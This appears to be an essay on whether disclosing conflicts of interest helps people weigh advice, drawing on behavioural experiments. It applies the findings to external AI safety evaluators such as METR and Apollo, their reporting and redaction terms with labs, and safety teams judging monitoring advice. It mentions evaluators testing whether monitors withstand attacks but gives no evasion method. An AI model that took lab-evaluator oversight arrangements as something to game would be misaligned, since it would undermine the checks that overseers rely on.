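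Knowing the average exaggeration wouldn't have solved the estimators' problem, because exaggeration varied more from adviser to adviser when ties were disclosed. Its standard deviation was $4.10 without disclosure and $6.35 with it, so an estimator who subtracted the right average would still have faced a variance of about 40 instead of 17. In the benchmark's terms, estimators learned from disclosure that there was a bias, but disclosure also increased t² because some advisers took much more advantage of disclosure than others.

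An evaluator at a lab has more to lose than an anonymous student in the coin-jar experiment, because engineers can check some claims and a researcher caught exaggerating may not be invited back. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure worked better when people could punish biased advisers or had many rounds of feedback, but they doubt that most real situations offer either. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) add that experiments that favour disclosure often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

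In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make advice more biased, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion depends on clients wanting accurate advice. A lab that hopes for a clean report might choose the most lenient evaluator, and competition would then encourage bias.

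At a lab, exaggeration would probably be subtler. A researcher who begins with "You all know METR worries about this" may feel free to overstate a danger, expecting the engineers to discount the warning.

### Following advice without trusting it

For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 people at a research truck parked in Pittsburgh. They paired each adviser with a stranger, who chose between two lotteries in front of the adviser and could see the prizes for both. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But some advisers would get a prize of their own only if the stranger chose lottery B, and the researchers had some of these advisers disclose this on the form they gave the stranger.

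Most advisers with a conflict of interest recommended B. Among strangers who got this recommendation, 53% followed it when the adviser didn't disclose the incentive, and 81% followed it when the adviser did. The strangers who were told about the incentive were less likely to think the adviser had put their interests first, but they reported more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

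Sah, Loewenstein and Cain think the disclosure worked like a request for a favour. "I get a prize if you choose B" informs the listener, but it can also sound like "please choose B". *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) describes a possible second source of pressure, the worry that turning down advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation that the adviser is corrupt. They found this concern in four experiments, which covered both financial and nonfinancial conflicts.

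Safety teams probably feel less of this pressure because they make many of their decisions after the adviser has left the room. It could still affect people who sit together every day. Suppose a visiting fellow mentions that her next job depends on the success of a monitoring project, then recommends extending the project. Colleagues who doubt the extension is worthwhile might agree to it anyway. An observer who counted adopted recommendations would conclude that the disclosure had increased her influence, even though it had made her colleagues trust her advice less.

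Listeners felt less pressure to follow the advice when an outside source disclosed the conflict, when adviser and listener didn't both know that the other knew, when the listener could change their mind later, and when they could decide in private. A lab can easily apply most of this. Its liaison could send the team a written list of an evaluator's ties before the first meeting, and the team could discuss the recommendations without the evaluator present. Having the liaison disclose the ties shouldn't make the warning less effective, since in later experiments trust fell by about the same amount whether the adviser or a third party disclosed the conflict.

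### When a conflict looks like a credential

People sometimes treat a declared tie as evidence of competence. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest led readers to trust bloggers' expertise more and made their posts more persuasive. Both effects weakened when readers thought carefully about what the disclosure meant.

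Payment can suggest that someone considers the adviser worth paying. A director skimming a memo might read that Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic and take this as proof of relevant experience, which lowers a² in the benchmark. An engineer who reads the same sentence more carefully might wonder whether Accenture would risk offending its partner, which raises t².

Disclosing a personal tie can also increase trust. In the experiment in *When research is me-search*, laypeople trusted a researcher about a third of a standard deviation more if she disclosed that the topic affected her personally. They also saw her as somewhat more expert, but didn't see her future findings as clearly more credible. An evaluator who left a lab after a safety incident might likewise strike people as sincere and well informed without persuading them that a particular test result is right.

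### The penalty for honest advisers

In the coin-jar and lottery studies, most advisers with a conflict gave bad advice, so trusting them less was often justified. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) studied what happens to an adviser who has a conflict but gives good advice. They ran six experiments with 1,766 people. In most, a client read an adviser's recommendation, chose between a better and a worse portfolio of prizes, and then said whether they would want a different adviser next time.

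| Advice and incentive | Wanted a new adviser, no disclosure | Wanted a new adviser, disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice that also earned the adviser a bonus | 14% | 33% |
| Same, but the adviser seemed to disclose voluntarily | 27% | 50% |
| Bad advice that earned the adviser a bonus | 32% | 56% |
| Good advice that cost the adviser a bonus | 19% | 20% |
| Same, and the client learned that the adviser hadn't chosen the incentive | 14% | 7% |

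Clients penalised the adviser even when they could see all the prizes and check that the advice was good. Clients with this full information were also more likely to choose the worse portfolio after a disclosure (13%) than without one (4%). Sah and Feiler suggest that people ask what kind of person would get into such a position, and so judge the adviser's character.

When good advice cost the adviser money, disclosure showed clients the sacrifice as well as the incentive. In the fourth row, credit for the sacrifice and blame for the incentive seem to have cancelled out. In the last row, clients had less reason to blame the adviser for having the incentive, so the credit outweighed the blame. The drop from 14% to 7% could be due to chance, but clients' ratings of the adviser's trustworthiness clearly rose, from 4.97 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale.

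If a consultant from Accenture's Faculty business recommends delaying a profitable release, mentioning her firm's commercial partnership would show that the advice goes against the firm's interests. She could also truthfully say that the firm's executives arranged the partnership, whereas someone who bought shares in a rival lab chose that tie personally.

Disclosing a tie damages the adviser's standing more than it reduces uptake of the advice. In the first experiment, 85% of clients took the good advice after a disclosure, compared with 93% without one, but the share who wanted a new adviser more than doubled. A safety team might fix every flaw an evaluator reports and then ask for someone else next time. The adoption rate for that visit would barely change, but the evaluator could lose their influence at the lab.

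Still, these clients knew their adviser only from a few lines of text and hadn't known about the conflict beforehand. Sah and Feiler acknowledge that people may react differently to a conflict they already know about or to an adviser they have known for years. People could excuse a longtime adviser's conflict or feel betrayed by it.

### How doctors and reviewers respond

Doctors who read about drug trials resemble a safety team more than people choosing prizes do, because they have the training to judge the work themselves. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested how doctors use funding statements. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the researchers gave 269 internists abstracts of trials of three invented drugs. They varied whether a trial's methods were strong,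 medium or weak, and the funding information in the abstract.

The doctors recognised better methods, but when a drug company had funded a trial, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in trials with public funding from the National Institutes of Health. Kesselheim and colleagues noted that company funding lowered the doctors' opinion of a trial regardless of its quality.

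Other trials with doctors have found less effect from disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a later experiment in which Dutch psychiatrists read about a fictitious antipsychotic. Disclosing industry funding did not measurably change how reliable or relevant they thought the results were, although many were wary of the industry in general. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who met drug company representatives or took company money found it more credible.

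A very strong disclosure can greatly reduce a study's perceived credibility. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, 50 hospital clinicians read about an antidepressant study. Its perceived credibility was 1.4 standard deviations lower when the description disclosed financial conflicts and said that someone else had secretly written the paper. But ghostwriting is misconduct as well as a tie, and the study can't separate the effect of the misconduct from the effect of the ties.

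*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) is the largest test, and it used real decisions at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over almost four years. The study randomly assigned 838 reviewers either to see authors' conflict-of-interest statements or not, and analysed reviews of 1,480 manuscripts. On a five-point scale, the average quality score was 2.74 with the statements and 2.70 without them. For manuscripts whose authors had conflicts, the scores were 2.96 and 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were in the authors' favour.

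The reviewers thought conflicts mattered and said they could correct for them. But John and colleagues report that when asked what score they would have given under the other condition, reviewers named an average of 2.67, almost the same as the actual 2.69. Lab Manager's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* quotes the researchers' explanation that reviewers have no agreed way to respond to disclosures. They might reject the paper or examine its methods more closely, and journals don't tell them which to do.

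### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in how much the readers knew, when they learned about the tie and how routine the disclosure was. No experiment varied all three, so the explanations below are partly guesswork.

Expert readers can judge some of the work directly, so they have less need to ask who paid for it. That fits the difference between the reviewers, who had the whole manuscript, and Kesselheim's doctors, who had only an abstract. But expertise doesn't make people indifferent to conflicts of interest, since the psychiatrists with more scientific experience were more sceptical. Disclosure may help most when readers know what to do with it. For example, an engineer who learns that an evaluator wants another contract could ask how many attacks the evaluator tried before declaring a monitor sound.

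Timing matters because advice is hard to forget. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or a low answer. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A safety team can protect itself by writing down its own estimate before it reads the evaluator's. This would also give the team the first estimate needed for the weight-of-advice formula.

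Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted a conflicted adviser's advice more when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. The effect seemed to require that both advisers disclosed their positions, the bad advice was clearly biased, and the two opinions arrived together. A lab that shows its engineers a conflicted evaluator's report in March and an independent check in June may therefore get little benefit from the check.

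Routine disclosures attract less attention. Journal reviewers see conflict statements all the time and may barely read them, whereas the doctors in Kesselheim's study knew it was about funding disclosures, so they had every reason to notice them. Routine disclosures are also less damaging. If every evaluator declares something, people can learn little about anyone's character from a declaration, and Sah and Feiler expect the penalty for disclosing to shrink.

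A lab therefore wants disclosures that are routine enough not to seem like confessions but specific enough that people read them. "Two of our five team members worked at Anthropic until 2025, and neither owns its shares" would meet both requirements, while "Staff may have relationships with AI developers" would be too vague.

In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues that policy should shift from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them. The field is so small that a lab can't always resolve them, but it can avoid treating disclosure as a substitute for choosing an adviser with no commercial ties to the lab.

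### What evaluators declare

METR has published unusually frank notes on its independence, which show that its terms with AI labs have changed. Its 2025 review of gpt-oss began with a warning that OpenAI had the right to approve the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and it states that none of the four could veto publication. METR sent them a draft a week beforehand as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

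However, the companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it had been slow to contest redactions and had left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to the assessment. It did this partly to keep good relations with companies, a concern that also shaped its later report on the Hugging Face incident.

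Any company could also have withdrawn without METR telling anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of companies have a serious problem, and that half of these would withdraw, compared with 10% of the rest. If the public saw a company withdraw, it should raise its estimate of the chance that the company has a serious problem from 20% to 56%, but it can't do this if the exit is silent.

The company's safety team is better informed than readers of the public report, because METR wrote a private report for each participant. Staff at a company that withdrew early might miss some findings, but redactions in the public report don't keep any findings from them.

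SecureBio has more systematic rules. It declares in every public report whether it received funding, discloses other conflicts that bear on the assessment, and says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. Canada's industry department, ISED, also recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. It suggests giving different amounts of technical detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need to know exactly how an attack worked.

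Declarations in a public report come too late to affect how engineers treat an evaluator during a visit. Charnock and colleagues cite a financial auditing rule that requires earlier disclosure, Rule 3526 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors. Before accepting a client, and every year after, an audit firm must describe in writing every relationship that could reasonably seem to affect its independence. It must also discuss the possible effects and confirm in writing that it is independent.

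The rule includes much of what the experiments support, since the declaration is routine, must be specific and comes before any findings. The required discussion may also encourage people to think about a tie rather than skim past it. But auditors make the declaration to the client's audit committee, which consists of directors. If labs copied the rule exactly, the board would learn about an evaluator's ties but the engineers might not. A lab could easily pass the declaration on to the team whose work the evaluator will examine.

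### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that by early October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. One source said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by October 8.

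Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

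Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since a new firm may not recognise a trade secret. But readers also have less of a record to judge a new firm by, so they have more reason to want its words unfiltered. Faculty was still settling its reporting terms with Anthropic when Reuters wrote about the dispute.

A lab with the right to approve a report can block any finding, so a published all-clear may exist only because the lab liked it. If the lab can redact only secrets, the conclusion stays in place, but the lab may remove the evidence for it. Charnock and colleagues recommend limiting labs to redactions of this kind and having the evaluator state whether any are material. Even without either right, a lab can influence a report through its comments. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after feedback from OpenAI,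 though they said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from the redactions.

### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

The agreement Apollo Research announced in November is more detailed. As thezvi quotes it, Apollo will publish two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

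An extra condition applies to anything Apollo learns by talking to employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The condition has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest to get from documents. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team routinely ignores a certain alarm. If no log proves this and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can't publish the claim. Apollo's right to report the refusal is still valuable, because readers would know that something was missing, which they wouldn't if Apollo left silently. But they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had refused because the claim was damaging, secret or false.

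Transluce's terms are stricter in one respect, because it can't share results about OpenAI's internal-only models with the public. OpenAI's own researchers could still use those results, so the restriction needn't reduce the weight they give Transluce's advice.

### Which disclosures can change weight inside the lab

| Practice | Effect on the weight the safety team gives advice | Effect on outside readers |
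|---|---|---|
| Declaring ties before the work starts | Could raise or lower it, if the ties are news to the team | Same, if the evaluator also publishes the declaration |
| Noting that the lab could approve the report | Little, since the team can read the private version | Should make them doubt favourable findings |
| Redacting the public report | Little | Leaves them less evidence to check |
| Requiring attestation for what employees say | Indirect, if it changes what employees tell the evaluator | Hides some claims, but can reveal that the lab refused to attest |

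Only the first practice gives the team new information about the adviser's possible bias. Most of the October dispute was therefore about how much the public should believe evaluators. Its outcome will have little direct effect on an engineer who has the full findings and can question the person who wrote them.

Publication terms could still affect the team indirectly. Engineers may discount a warning if they suspect that the evaluator mainly wants a dramatic report. Clear terms on what the evaluator can publish, agreed before the visit, might reduce that suspicion. Letting the lab approve the report before publication would reduce it further, but the lab could then keep findings from the public.

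The attestation rule could also affect how much employees tell Apollo. An engineer may speak more freely knowing that an offhand remark won't appear in print. But when OpenAI is asked to attest to a claim, managers could realize that somebody has been talking, and in a small team they might guess who. After the October dismissals, employees could easily decide that it's safer to say nothing, and Apollo's private advice would then be less well informed.

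Public findings can also put pressure on a lab's decision-makers. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report at least quarterly and list the recommendations that a lab hasn't addressed. If a lab extends its monitoring because the same gap has appeared in two reports, the share of the evaluator's recommendations that it adopts will rise, even if its safety team thinks no better of the advice than before.
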